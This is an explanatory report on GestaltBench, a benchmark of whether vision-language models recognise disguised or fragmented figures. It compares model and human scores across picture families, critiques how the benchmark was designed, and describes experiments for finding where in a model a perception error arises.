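GestaltBench, from November 2026, tests whether models can organise scattered or disguised parts into a whole. It contains 12 families of pictures and a comparison set of ordinary animal photographs. Pu and colleagues found that 11 models averaged 18.7% across the 12 families and 78.4% on the photographs. The best model, GLM-5V-Turbo, reached 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the pictures.

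The averages combine very different results:

| What the viewer has to recognise | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in sparse black-and-white contours | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| Phrases split between letters and their shadows | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Mirrored text | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Chinese text with strokes missing | 78.1% | 62.9% |
| Animals drawn with text symbols | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Numbers and other figures in coloured dots | 46.6% | 65.7% |
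| Phrases hidden in a scene | 17.5% | 88.6% |
| Words hidden in a scene | 8.4% | 82.9% |
| People in abstract portraits | 7.9% | 57.1% |
| Chinese idioms fused into one character, harder set | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Animals hidden in a scene | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Chinese idioms fused into one character, easier set | 1.0% | 62.9% |

In four families, the best model scored above the human average, but no single model was best in every family. GLM-5V-Turbo, which led on the sparse contours, described a cow drawn with text symbols as a portrait of a person with long hair.

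These results provide little direct evidence about geometric shapes. Seven families have words or phrases as targets, three have animals, one has portraits, and the last mixes digits, letters, words and objects. A viewer can guess a word from part of it, such as "hope" from "hop" in a scene, but can't tell how many sides a polygon has from three clear ones.

### Prompts, people and models in GestaltBench

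The article describes its main test as open-ended, and the answers were, but the prompts included hints about what kind of target to look for. This contradicts the article's statement at one point that models received no hints for particular tasks. The prompt for hidden words, for example, explained that parts of the scene formed letters and suggested viewing it as if from a distance. It then asked what English word was in the image and for a detailed description of the image.

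Pu and colleagues also gave three models a more directed test, with the same 60 questions and scoring as one group of two people. The people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. The models' scores were close to their results in the main test, so the long descriptions probably did not cause their failures.

Each human score in the table is based on only 35 answers, so a score of 71.4% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if the answers were independent, which they were not, because several people saw the same pictures. People's 75-point lead on hidden animals is far too large to be due to chance, but the models' 17-point lead on sparse contours is uncertain. Removing unrecognisable pictures also favours people in any comparison.

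In a final experiment, instead of naming pictures, participants had to pick every one in a grid of nine that contained a given target, such as a zebra. People got 66% of the 16 grids exactly right, and the three models averaged 21%. The models solved only grids of sparse contours. They solved none of the grids with hidden words, while people solved 96% of them. So the models' difficulty is not just in finding the right name.

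The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5V-Turbo, Llama 4 Maverick, LLaVA-NeXT-110B and Mistral Large 3. They did not include any Claude model, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The scores of these missing models are hard to predict because newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6%, while the older GPT-5.1 averaged 22.3%.

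The models also had no tools. Blurring or shrinking a picture can make large hidden letters easier to see, much as squinting does for people. A model that can edit images might do much better on the hidden words, even if its encoder works the same way.

### Finding the cause of an error

A linear decoder is the most direct way to check whether the image encoder has lost information. If the decoder fails, the information may still be present in a form it can't use. Researchers can then try a more flexible decoder or enlarge the relevant part of the picture. If the model succeeds on the enlarged part, the encoder had probably lost detail at the original size.

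When the decoder succeeds but the model still answers wrongly, the language part is the likely cause. Changing only the language part and keeping the encoder would test this. Labels can help too, but only if the model still has to see the shapes. The numbers in Chen and colleagues' counting experiment meet this condition, but the letters on the heptagon's sides do not.

A detailed answer can also show at which stage a model made an error. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) prompts GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 to list the type and centre of every shape before giving the counts. If a model lists eight correct positions and then reports seven shapes, it made the mistake after finding them. If one position is missing, the model may have overlooked that shape or left it out of the list.

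When a model answers from familiarity instead, its errors cluster around the usual answer, as with Gemini's five circles, and changing the picture has little effect. The best test keeps the visual task the same and removes the familiar object. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses this approach, with questions about an animal's legs, circles and unnamed "target shapes". If a model can count five circles but says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the error is probably not caused by an inability to count.

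Familiar expectations still mislead recent models, though how much depends heavily on the test. In *SABRE* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.0% and 60.3% on two older sets of questions about pictures that contradict expectations, and 22.3% on the paper's new set.

These causes can also occur together. If the encoder's signal is weak, the language model may fall back on the familiar answer. The high decoder scores on BlindTest rule this out for the two small models on circles and crossing lines, but nobody has ruled it out for heptagons.

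Suppose a model calls an octagon with its corners erased a circle. The experimenter would first show it the whole octagon. If it calls that a circle too, the gaps didn't cause the error. Otherwise, the experimenter would show it a triangle and a square with their corners erased. If it calls them circles too, "circle" is probably its default answer for broken outlines. If it gets them right, the experimenter could ask for the position of every stroke in the octagon. Eight correct positions would show that the encoder kept the strokes but the model failed to work out which shape they form. With an open model, the experimenter could then use a linear decoder to test whether the encoder's output also distinguishes the broken octagon from a broken heptagon. Outside researchers can't normally do this with models such as GPT-6.2 Astra because they can't access the encoder's activity.
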